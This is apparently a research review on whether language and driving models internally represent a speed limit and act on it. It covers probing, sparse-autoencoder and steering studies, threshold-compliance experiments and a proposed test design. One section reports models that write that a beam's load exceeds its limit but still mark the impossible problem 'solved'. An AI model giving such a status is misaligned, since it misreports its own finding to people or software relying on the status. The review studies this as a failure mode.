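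| How fast is the camera car going? | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| How fast is the other vehicle going? | 68.3% | 39.2% |

The models also confused the two vehicles' speeds. When the prompt stated the camera car's speed and included five frames, the models' estimates of the other vehicle's speed had a median correlation of 0.84 with the camera car's speed and only 0.34 with the other vehicle's actual speed. A feature that appears to detect another driver speeding could therefore be responding to the camera car's speed.

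Other driving models use what they represent about nearby traffic. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used probes to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from models' activations, then corrected the predictions that were wrong. This made the car's own plan, which they also read with probes, safer. The result is causal evidence, which Winter and colleagues' probes don't provide, but it concerns positions rather than speeds.

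### Finetuning and a model built for driving

Winter and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-VL separately for each task. The table shows the average errors in km/h with five frames, before and after finetuning on numerical speeds.

| Task | Fixed guess | Answers before | Probe before | Answers after | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle's speed | 11.7 | 15.5 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Own speed | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 to 5.8 (three models) | 2.9 | 3.0 |
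| Own speed in three seconds | 10.7 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Finetuning closed the gap between what a probe could read about the car's own speed and what the model answered. It also made the speed easier for a probe to read. When the researchers finetuned the model on speed ranges, changing only the language part worked almost as well as changing the whole model. This suggests that much of the original problem was in turning information the model already had into an answer.

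Even after finetuning, Qwen3-VL gave coarse answers for the car's own speed. It used only 44 different whole numbers, and 82% of those above zero were even, although a probe on the same activations gave a smooth range of speeds. A model that seldom writes odd numbers will rarely report 51 or 53 km/h, so its activations may be more informative than its answers near a speed limit.

The training labels also affected what the model learned. After finetuning on numerical speeds, it scored 88.7% when asked which range the car's own speed fell in. But finetuning on ranges left it with an average numerical error of 15.5 km/h, worse than before finetuning. Similarly, a model trained to recognise speeds above one fixed limit might not learn to report the speed itself, which it would need for other limits.

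The researchers also tested Alpamayo-1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model already trained for driving that can output actions as well as text. Probes for the other vehicle's speed range scored 60.7% on Alpamayo-1.5, compared with 41.1% on Qwen3-VL before finetuning. For the car's own speed, the scores were about equal, at 74.4% for Alpamayo-1.5 and 77.3% for Qwen3-VL.

Alpamayo-1.5's written answers scored poorly on all three tasks, between 29.7% and 44.3%. Finetuning raised its score for the car's own speed from 44.3% to 79.4%. Winter and colleagues did not test the part of the model that controls the car, which works from the activations rather than the written answers. The model might therefore drive at a suitable speed even though it can't report that speed reliably.

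### A control vector for speed

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) had already found a direction for speed in transformers that predict where road users will go from their past movement, a map and the state of traffic lights. They divided forward speeds into low (below 25 km/h), moderate (25 to 50 km/h) and high (above 50 km/h). In one model trained on Waymo's driving data, a linear probe identified the speed class 94.5% of the time.

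To test whether the model uses this information, Taş and Wagner subtracted activations for slow road users from activations for fast ones and used the main direction of difference as a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations changed the predicted speed. After they refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a setting of −50 slowed the predicted movement by about 50%. The vector's quality depended on which speeds they compared. The table gives the correlation between the amount of the vector added and the change in predicted speed.

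| Slower examples | Faster examples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 km/h | Above 50 km/h | 0.993 |
| Below 25 km/h | 25 to 50 km/h | 0.994 |
| 25 to 50 km/h | Above 50 km/h | 0.355 |

Taş and Wagner chose the 50 km/h boundary from the distribution of speeds in the data, though it is also a common urban speed limit. The comparison across that boundary produced by far the worst vector. It should have been a good way to find a strong signal for exceeding 50 km/h, if the model had one. The model could still have a signal that is weak, non-linear or present in only some of the examples.

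The vector isn't specific to speed either. Before refinement, it was only 11.5 degrees from the vector for acceleration and 10.9 degrees from the one that separates vehicles from pedestrians. Fast road users are usually vehicles, so a direction learned from fast and slow examples can combine properties that occur together. A speeding direction learned from ordinary traffic would have the same problem, because speeding tends to coincide with other things, such as open roads.

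### Features in end-to-end planners

An end-to-end planner turns camera images into a planned path without separate, hand-built stages for perception and planning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small planner that uses one front camera, the car's movement over the past four seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The planner generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and picks the one it scores best.

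Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that were often active together and found four clusters. Two corresponded to left and right turns. The other two corresponded to slow and fast driving on a straight course, with average speeds about one standard deviation below and above the mean. The researchers gave the autoencoder no speed labels, but the planner receives the car's past speed as an input, so these clusters mainly show that the planner keeps this information until it outputs a path.

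They also checked how much the features depend on the camera. They ran 9,000 images with every combination of three instructions and two past movements (a stopped car and a car moving steadily). The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The past movement alone accounted for 24.0%.

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that respond to the camera images by editing those images and leaving the other inputs unchanged. In one example, turning a green light red changed the chosen path from driving on to stopping. They then increased individual features directly. Increasing one of them reliably increased braking, by 0.7 standard deviations at the highest setting.

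However, the link between these two tests was weak. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing it should make the planner brake. The effect went in the expected direction in only 61% of cases, and the correlation was 0.172. A feature that responds to a speed-limit sign might likewise have little influence on the car's speed. The edits covered traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians but not speed-limit signs, although the same method could turn a 50 sign into a 30 sign.

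In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used sparse autoencoders to correct GTRS, a planner that scores possible paths separately for progress, collision risk, traffic lights and other criteria. They analyzed how features affect these scores, then switched off three that seemed harmful. The table shows some of the results on a driving benchmark, where higher scores are better.

| Measure | Before | After |
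|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score also exceeded the 0.524 that the planner achieved without the autoencoder. The car complied better with rules about where to drive, but none of the reported measures covers speeding. The drop in progress may mean that the car drove more slowly, which would reduce speeding on some roads even if the planner took no account of the limit.

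Two other findings matter for anyone looking for a speeding feature. A feature for a car ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that the traffic-light score is highest when there is no traffic light. A score for obeying the speed limit could similarly be high because the car is within the limit or because the planner hasn't detected a limit.

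A larger autoencoder is not always better for finding a single feature that tracks speed. For each of the car's speed, acceleration and driving instruction, the researchers found the feature that tracked it best. The average correlation was 0.85 with 256 features but between 0.76 and 0.80 with 1,024, because the larger autoencoders of the same type spread the information over more features.

### The missing speed limit

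Taş and Wagner, Winter and colleagues, Gagvani and colleagues, and Motzkus and Bernhard do not list a posted limit among their networks' inputs, use one as a label, or try to read one from the activations. Their results therefore cover the car's speed but not the limit it is compared with. Speed is the easier of the two to represent, particularly for the planners, which receive it directly.

The networks may still have learned something about limits. Cameras can capture speed-limit signs, and a network that imitates human drivers could learn to slow down after passing one. It could instead learn only how fast people usually drive on each kind of road. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary the limit while keeping the road and traffic the same.

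### Finetuning on traffic rules

Another approach is to train a driving model to obey speed rules and measure how often it breaks them. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, using a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The model receives a camera image, the car's current state and a navigation instruction, and outputs steering and throttle commands and a written explanation.

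The researchers first trained the model to copy an automated driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on three rules from the UK's Highway Code: keeping a suitable speed, keeping a safe distance and giving way to people such as pedestrians. The model proposed several actions for each image, and a separate program predicted how the car would move and checked that movement against the rules. Actions gained reward for obeying the rules and lost reward for differing from the automated driver's.

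The speed rule has the same form as the legal test for speeding. The program calculated a desired speed as the lowest of four thresholds:

desired speed = min(S_layout, S_users, S_weather, S_visibility)

Each S is the highest speed suitable for one condition: the road layout, nearby road users, the weather or visibility. The model broke the rule if its predicted speed exceeded the desired speed. The desired speed depends on the circumstances, as a legal limit does, but the formula has no term for the posted limit. A car on an icy road could therefore exceed the desired speed while staying well below the posted limit.

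The posted limit did appear elsewhere in the training, in written explanations that the model learned to reproduce and that compared the car's speed with the limit. Dagda and colleagues don't state whether the prompt gave the model the limit, and they didn't test whether the model's own comparisons were correct.

After copying the automated driver, the model scored 0.92 for the speed rule on a scale from −1 (always broken) to 1 (always obeyed), meaning it obeyed the rule 96% of the time. All three versions of reinforcement learning raised this score to 1.00. The biggest improvement was on icy roads, where compliance rose from 43.6% to 100%. The researchers attribute the earlier failures to the automated driver, which didn't always follow the rules itself.

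The reward for the speed rule may not have caused much of this improvement. When Dagda and colleagues removed that rule from the reward and retrained the model, it broke the rule in 0.2% of cases, compared with 0.1% with the rule included. Rewards for keeping a safe distance and giving way also encourage slower driving, which might have been enough to keep violations rare.

On straight roads, the most compliant version also braked more often than the other two (38.7% of cases, against about 30%) and accelerated less often (4%, against about 10%). Its commands also became closer to the automated driver's, so it didn't just slow down everywhere. But a model can obey a speed rule by learning to be cautious in certain conditions, without calculating a threshold and comparing its speed with it. Dagda and colleagues measured only the model's outputs, so its perfect score doesn't show which method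 it uses.

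## Representing a legal rule and acting on a stated limit

A model that answers a speeding question by applying the law must have a concept of the offence, work out that 62 exceeds a limit of 50, and base its answer on that result. Studies from late 2026 suggest that a model can have some of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a probe can detect a legal concept in a model that has compared no numbers, and a model can write that a value is over a limit and then answer as if it were not.

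### Legal factors in trade-secret cases

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for legal concepts inside Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, three small open models. They used 26 factors from CATO, a catalogue legal experts compiled for trade secret disputes. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. One factor, for example, is that a competitor could learn the secret by reverse engineering, such as by taking the product apart. This favours the defendant, because information that anyone can obtain from the product is hardly secret. A separate factor is that the defendant actually reverse-engineered the product.

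A language model wrote short passages about fictional companies. After two other models checked the labels, the collection had 6,992 passages that express a factor and 901 that express none. In a human check of 220 passages, 217 labels were correct.

Zhang and Ashley trained a linear probe for each factor and tested it on new passages. The AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model, so the probes almost always ranked a passage with the factor above one without it. The best single sparse autoencoder feature for each factor had an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00. In the middle layer of each model, one selected feature had an average AUC of about 0.95 and five together about 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random features.

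The main reservation is that the probes and features may respond to the wording that usually expresses a factor, since a classifier that saw only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage was also almost perfect. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the models use any of these features when they answer legal questions.

A high AUC can also hide confusion between related concepts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best for both "could be reverse-engineered" and "was reverse-engineered". Passages about the first make up about 4% of the negative examples for the second, so a feature that responded equally to both concepts would lose only about 0.02 of AUC. The equivalent for traffic would be a feature that responds equally to a car that can go 120 mph and a driver who is going 120 mph.

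None of the 26 factors involves a numeric limit, so a model can represent them without comparing any numbers.

A model can have a legal concept without knowing the number in force. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on particular dates. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.7% of 880 values right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 40.2%. Most wrong answers were numbers that appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history. Models probably recall common speed limits more reliably, but a model with a perfect concept of speeding would still misjudge a driver if it recalled the wrong limit.

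### A search for features that detect violations

A causal test can change the conclusion considerably. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect violations of grammatical rules. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, and picked the sparse autoencoder features that were more active on the ungrammatical ones. They then switched these features off in six models with up to 9 billion parameters and checked three predictions:

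- The ungrammatical sentences should become more probable.
- The grammatical sentences should hardly change.
- The effect should be larger on the ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical ones.

The first prediction held for many of the 13 kinds of grammatical rule, but the features usually affected grammatical sentences too. All three predictions held in the same layer, with statistically significant effects, for only one kind of rule in one model, GPT-2. No feature was common to all kinds of rule.

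Hardy and Padó note that their ranking method or the autoencoders could have missed the right features, and that the information could be spread over several layers. Grammar also differs from law in many ways. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a general "rule broken" feature that would cover speeding, and it shows that a feature can be more active on violations without being specific to them.

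### Loads and speeds beyond a mechanical limit

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied numeric limits directly, but examined only the models' outputs. They gave 12 models engineering problems about a steel beam that collapses above a certain load, or a turbine disk that bursts above a certain speed. In one problem, the model had to calculate the stresses left in a disk after it had run at 21,090 rpm. The disk would have burst at 20,881 rpm, so the problem has no answer.

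The researchers measured how far each problem was from the limit as a proportion:

m = v/L − 1

Here v is the stated load or speed and L is the physical limit. For the disk, m is 1%. For a driver doing 62 in a 50 zone, m would be 24%. In the main experiment, the impossible beam problems exceeded the limit by 0.3% to 30%, and the impossible disk problems by 0.3% to 6%. The solvable problems were below the limit by the same percentages. Another set included problems as close as 0.01% to the limit, both above and below it.

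The prompt gave v but not L, which the model could calculate from the dimensions and the material. It asked the model to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", but did not warn that some problems were impossible. The researchers counted "cannot solve" or a missing value as a rejection. In separate questions, they asked only for the limit. The table shows the results for six of the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

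| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The 12 models together rejected 60% of the impossible beams and 81% of the impossible disks, counting calls that produced no answer as failures. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave ordinary answers to 74 of their 114 impossible problems. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since their median errors were at most 0.014% when separate questions asked them to calculate the limits, and they accepted beams that were 10% to 30% over the limit. However, the separate questions don't show what a model calculated in any particular failed reply.

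Fable 5.1 behaved as if it allowed a small tolerance above the limit. In a test with closely spaced loads, it accepted all six beams that were 0.03% over the limit and rejected all six that were 0.1% over, although it could calculate the limit more precisely. Some tolerance is reasonable in engineering, where the given numbers may be rounded, but a legal limit is strict. A model that treated 50 mph as "about 50" would apply the wrong rule to a driver just above it.

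### Replies that state the violation and answer anyway

In 27 of the 74 accepted replies, all from the two Opus models, the model wrote that the limit had been passed or gave a limit below the stated value, but still reported the status as "solved". For example, when a beam's load exceeded the collapse load by 30%, Opus 5 wrote that the load was above the collapse load and then reported a bending moment for the beam. Another 29 replies were consistent with the model having solved a changed problem, such as one with a stronger beam. The remaining 18 showed no sign of a check.

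Ambiguity in the beam problems explains only some of the failures. The problems didn't specify which of two beam sections sets the strength at the middle support. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but 14 of the 20 impossible beams become solvable with the stronger one. When Yang and Wang added the standard rule and said that the numbers were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 beams, compared with none in a simultaneous run of the original text. It still accepted the other 15, though in 13 of those replies it stated that the load was too high.

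Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference either. With the tool, it accepted 28 impossible problems, and in 22 of them its own code had printed a limit below the stated value.

Yang and Wang (2026) had seen this pattern before, in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave three recent Claude models 30 impossible mechanics problems each, and the models failed to reject 12 of the 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply might find this helpful, but software that checks only the status would let an impossible design through.

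### Asking only whether the limit is exceeded

The wording of the request made a large difference. Yang and Wang wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible, with the assumptions stated explicitly. In some prompts they asked for full answers, and in others they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed without failing.

When asked only whether each problem was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible problems and none of the 40 solvable ones. When asked for full answers with a single status, it accepted 21 of the same impossible problems, and in ten of those replies it stated that the value was over the limit. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash only on beams. It rejected all 20 impossible beam problems and no solvable ones when asked only about feasibility, but had accepted six of the impossible ones in full answers with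 a single status.

The two models can therefore make the comparison when it is the whole task. This doesn't prove that they make it during a full answer, where the question is different and the model may never calculate the limit. The replies that state the violation are better evidence that they do. For speeding, the feasibility question would be "Is the driver over the limit?" and the full answer would be a plan for the rest of the driver's journey. A model could answer the question correctly but overlook the speeding when planning the journey.

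Yang and Wang also tried giving the models a sheet with the exact limit. Across three models, this raised rejections to 79 of 80 when the sheet gave a single status, and to 80 of 80 when it gave a status for each requested quantity. But the sheet also labeled the value "above" or "below" the limit, so the models could have followed the word without comparing the numbers. The experiment shows that the models can act on a stated violation, but not that they can act on a stated limit when they have to make the comparison themselves.

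Other changes had mixed effects. On the original beams, Opus 5's rejections rose from 3 to 10 of 20 when the prompt told it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, and to 14 when it could give each quantity its own status. On the new problems, separate statuses did not consistently help. With a single status, Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 problems with no other valid answer and 18 of 20 with three other valid answers. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the failures, that the model accepts an impossible problem to avoid discarding the answers that are still valid. If that were the reason, it should reject fewer problems as the number of valid answers grows.

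When a scoring rule deducted nine points for a wrong answer, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from 5, with no false rejections. But under the same rule, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 solvable beam problems. A test of whether a model acts on a limit therefore needs both solvable and impossible problems, because a model that rejected everything would pass a test containing only impossible ones.

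### Following a stated confidence threshold

In the mechanics problems, the models had to calculate the limit. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) stated the threshold in the prompt. The main tests used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three training stages in each of four model families. The models answered short factual questions under a rule such as "abstain if your probability of being correct is below 75%". To follow the rule, a model must have abstention available as a reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

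With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%, but the rise does not show that the models followed the rule. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, whereas a model that followed the rule would not abstain less at a higher threshold. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

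Abstention was already at 93% with a threshold of 50%, so it had little room to rise. However, four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the extra line, models were also inconsistent on individual questions, sometimes declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. They did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case.

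Moon then gave the models both numbers. Each prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 80%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. A speeding question that states both the car's speed and the limit has the same form. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly at it.

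Models of similar size can compare plain numbers almost perfectly, so these models may have made the comparison correctly but had trouble applying it. Or some may have relied on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only an abstract quiz, the average rose to 0.182. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the version with the question. But when they answered questions themselves and had to estimate the probability, a higher threshold still barely changed how often they declined.

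Training helped only partly. Moon trained the model OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 17% of questions when the threshold was 30% and 31% when it was 50%, although the lower threshold should have allowed more answers. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5%.

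Applying the threshold outside the model was more dependable. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the model's rating of its answer into a probability, and kept the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at a threshold of 90%. Like comparing probe readings of a speed and a limit, this doesn't show that the model makes the comparison itself. When the conversion was based on a different set of questions, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than always abstaining.

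### Evidence that some models do use a threshold

Larger models seem to respond more to a stated threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on questions with four options. They told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and both its confidence and the threshold helped predict its decisions.

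The cutoff was in the wrong place, though. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at a threshold of about 46%, but it was equally likely to abstain. The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. A speeding detector with these faults would become more active as the speed rose relative to the limit, but it would not switch on at the legal boundary.

Kumaran and colleagues also found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. They pushed the activations along this direction while the model chose between answering and abstaining, without a stated threshold. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Most of the effect came with a shift in the probabilities of the options, and less with a change in how the model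 used those probabilities to decide.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents only confidence. The researchers chose the examples by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to abstaining, so the direction may also represent a general tendency to abstain.

### Internal judgments and final answers

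Other studies compare the information researchers can read inside a model with the model's final behavior. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), researchers negated a question or swapped which reply stood for which judgment. These changes lowered the AUC of the models' verdicts by 0.127, but lowered the AUC of a judgment read from the activations by only 0.024. When negation made a model give a different verdict on the same input, the internal judgment still matched the model's verdict on the original question.

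Researchers could apply the same test to speeding by asking a model whether a driver is within the limit, instead of over it. This would separate the model's representation of "over the limit" from its representation of the answer "yes", which Bhardia and colleagues could not do with their questions about plain numbers.

A judgment that a probe can read from a model's activations can also fail to affect the model's answer. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear probe on layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written replies identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The difference of 53 percentage points does not precisely measure unused information, because an AUC involves no cutoff, whereas the 45.1% depends on how readily the model gives a warning. The probe also learned from labelled examples.

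*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that can call external tools, such as a search engine. Linear probes could detect both whether the model needed a tool and whether it would call one, but the two often didn't match. How well the probes detected need varied greatly between tasks.

These mismatches affect what a causal test can show. Suppose a model has a feature that correctly represents v > L but doesn't use it when planning a journey. Switching the feature off would leave the plan unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature is unrelated to speeding. It could still control the model's answer to a direct question about the limit.

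## Testing for a feature that means over the speed limit

Researchers have found signals for comparing prices, line widths and plain numbers, but apparently not for comparing a vehicle's speed with the legal limit. The experiment proposed below is meant to find such a signal or rule it out. It requires a model with open weights that already answers questions about speeding correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a good first choice, because Hindupur and colleagues have identified the layers where it compares two numbers, as well as a direction that represents the result.

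### Four features that would look alike

An over-the-limit feature represents whether the speed is higher than the limit. A researcher could look for one by running prompts about speeding and lawful drivers through the model and keeping the features that are more active for the speeding ones, but this could also pick up other features. One might become more active as the speed rises, another might respond to words about exceeding, such as "over" and "beyond", and a third might switch on whenever the speed passes 50, whatever the limit is.

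| Prompt | High speed | Words about exceeding | Speed above 50 | v > L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 50 mph and the driver is doing 62. | High | Off | On | On |
| The limit is 70 mph and the driver is doing 62. | High | Off | On | Off |
| The limit is 30 mph and the driver is doing 35. | Low | Off | Off | On |
| The limit is 50 mph and the driver never went beyond 25. | Low | On | Off | Off |

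The researcher can distinguish the high-speed feature from the fixed-number one by raising the speed from 49 to 51 in a 70 zone. The fixed-number feature would switch on, while the high-speed feature would barely change.

A feature's label is a poor guide to what the feature detects. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features, lists one in GPT-2 small that a language model labelled "phrases indicating surpassing a limit or extending further". The feature is active on about one token in 9,000, and the token whose score it raises most is "beyond". It comes from the residual stream after the first of GPT-2's 12 layers, well before the MLPs that carry out the greater-than comparison. It therefore probably responds to the word "beyond" and similar phrases, and would not activate on text about a driver doing 62 in a 50 zone. Neuronpedia shows no examples of text that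 activates the feature, so this interpretation is hard to check.

### What a guess from one number can score

The obvious way to build the test is to pair each limit with one speed above it and one below:

| Limit | Within the limit | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 mph | 40 mph |
| 50 mph | 40 mph | 60 mph |
| 70 mph | 60 mph | 80 mph |

Someone who sees only the limit can get at most 50% right, because each limit appears once with each answer. Someone who sees only the speed can get four out of six right, or 67%, because a driver at 20 mph is always within the limit and a driver at 80 mph is always over it, while 40 and 60 mph each appear once with each answer.

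Dropping the cases of 20 in a 30 zone and 80 in a 70 zone lowers the accuracy of guessing from speed alone to 50%. But the 30 limit now appears only with a speeding driver and the 70 limit only with a lawful one, so guessing from the limit alone is right in three cases out of four (75%).

In any finite set of cases, the speed alone or the limit alone gives some clue to the answer. A rule that uses only the speed can always get at least half the cases right by giving each speed its more common answer. It gets exactly half only if every speed is over the limit as often as it is within it. The same holds for a rule that uses only the limit. If the largest number in the set appears as a limit, no speed is over it, so a rule that uses only the limit can get more than half the cases right. If it appears only as a speed, it is over every limit, so a rule that uses only the speed can get more than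 half right.

1. If M is the limit in some case, no speed in the set exceeds it, so every driver under that limit is within it. The limit-only rule gets all of these cases right and scores above 50%.
2. If M is not a limit, it must be a speed, and every limit is lower. Every driver at that speed is therefore over the limit, and the speed-only rule scores above 50%.

One of these must be true, which completes the proof. It also covers drivers at exactly the limit, since they count as within it.

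Adding limits makes the speed alone less predictive of the answer, but still better than chance. With n evenly spaced limits and speeds halfway between them, the speed-only rule is right (n + 1)/(2n) of the time, which is 67% for three limits and 58% for the six from 20 to 70 mph. The researcher should report how well the speed alone and the limit alone predict the answer, and compare every probe and feature with the better of the two.

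Scoring the cases in groups of three gives a stricter test:

- 40 mph in a 30 zone (over)
- 40 mph in a 50 zone (within)
- 60 mph in a 50 zone (over)

The first and second cases in each group differ only in the limit, so a feature that depends only on the speed must get one of them wrong. The second and third differ only in the speed, so a feature that depends only on the limit must get one of those wrong.

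A feature could still pass the test on one group for the wrong reason. Suppose its activity is v − L/2, which gives too little weight to the limit. Its values in this group are 25, 15 and 35, so a cutoff of 20 classifies all three cases correctly. In a second group, with 60 in a 50 zone, 60 in a 70 zone and 80 in a 70 zone, the values are 35, 25 and 45. Here 25 has to count as within the limit, but in the first group it had to count as over. The researcher should therefore use the same cutoff for every group, so that a feature like this one fails the test.

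### Test cases that the probe has not seen

A probe trained on limits of 30, 50 and 70 might learn those three cases separately, so the main test should use other limits. Each further change to the prompts guards against a particular mistake.

| Change | Example | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New limits | 38 in a 35 zone | Memorising common limits |
| Small margins | 49, 50 and 51 in a 50 zone | Comparing only the tens, or counting the limit itself as over |
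| Three-digit numbers | 95 km/h where the limit is 110 | Detecting the extra digit |
| Mixed units | 50 mph where the limit is 70 km/h | Comparing only the numerals |
| Speed before limit | "Doing 62 where the limit is 50" | Detecting that the second number is larger |
| Reversed question | "Is the driver within the limit?" | Detecting the answer "yes" |
| Minimum speed | 62 where the minimum is 50 | Treating any larger number as a breach |

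Small margins make it harder to include each speed as both lawful and speeding. The researcher can do this for 58 mph by using 58 in a 50 zone, 58 in a 60 zone and 68 in a 60 zone, which puts the lawful driver only 2 mph under the limit. Using 52, 52 and 62 mph in the same zones puts both speeding drivers only 2 mph over.

Sasaki and colleagues asked about both larger and smaller quantities, and placed the quantities before or after the question. The speeding test should also combine its changes, because a probe could work when either the question is reversed or the order is changed, but fail when both are.

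The limit can also change while every number in the prompt stays the same. Under the Texas *Transportation Code*, a school bus on a numbered highway outside town has a limit of 60 mph if it has passed a commercial vehicle inspection and 50 mph if it has not, so a bus doing 55 mph is over the limit only if it has not passed. Testing the model with and without the rule in the prompt would show whether it fails to recall the rule or fails to compare the speed with the limit.

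### Patching the speed and the limit separately

A feature that accurately predicts whether the speed is over the limit may only correlate with the comparison, so the next step is to change one number at a time inside the model. Starting from a prompt with a speed of 62 and a limit of 50, the researcher replaces the activations at the limit's tokens with those from a prompt with a limit of 70, in layers before the model compares the numbers. A separate patch does the same for the speed. The table shows how a feature for v > L and two features that depend on only one number should respond.

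| Patch | Resulting case | Speed above 55 | Limit below 60 | v > L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 in a 50 zone | On | On | On |
| Limit to 70 | 62 in a 70 zone | On | Off | Off |
| Speed to 45 | 45 in a 50 zone | Off | On | Off |
| Speed to 80, limit to 70 | 80 in a 70 zone | On | Off | On |
| Speed to 45, limit to 30 | 45 in a 30 zone | Off | On | On |

The double patches matter because they change both numbers but leave the driver over the limit. A feature that reacts to any disturbance would switch off in these cases too.

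The researcher then patches the feature by copying its value from a lawful case into a speeding one. This should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Wu and colleagues similarly swapped yes-or-no variables between price prompts. If the model still outputs 62 for the speed and 50 for the limit when asked, the patch probably hasn't copied the numbers too. As a control, copying the value from a case of 35 in a 30 zone into a case of 62 in a 50 zone should leave the answer unchanged, because both drivers are speeding.

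If the feature is a set of directions found with distributed alignment search, the result could depend on how many directions the search is allowed to use. Sasaki and colleagues repeated their search with 256 to 2,048 dimensions in total and reached the same conclusion. A speeding study should also repeat its search with different numbers of dimensions.

### Comparing the probe with the model's own output

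A probe that detects speeding may tell a researcher no more than the model's output probabilities do. A simple way to check is to measure the answer gap:

answer gap = score of "yes" − score of "no"

A model that must choose between the two words outputs "yes" when the gap is positive. The gap can contain useful information even if the model always gives the same answer, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found with questions about logic in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*

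Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its stated premises. Half did, and each of the others had one edit that made it wrong. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 on forms of argument that were not in its training data. But the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" had an AUC of 0.89 without any probe, because this gap was always positive but tended to be larger for valid conclusions.

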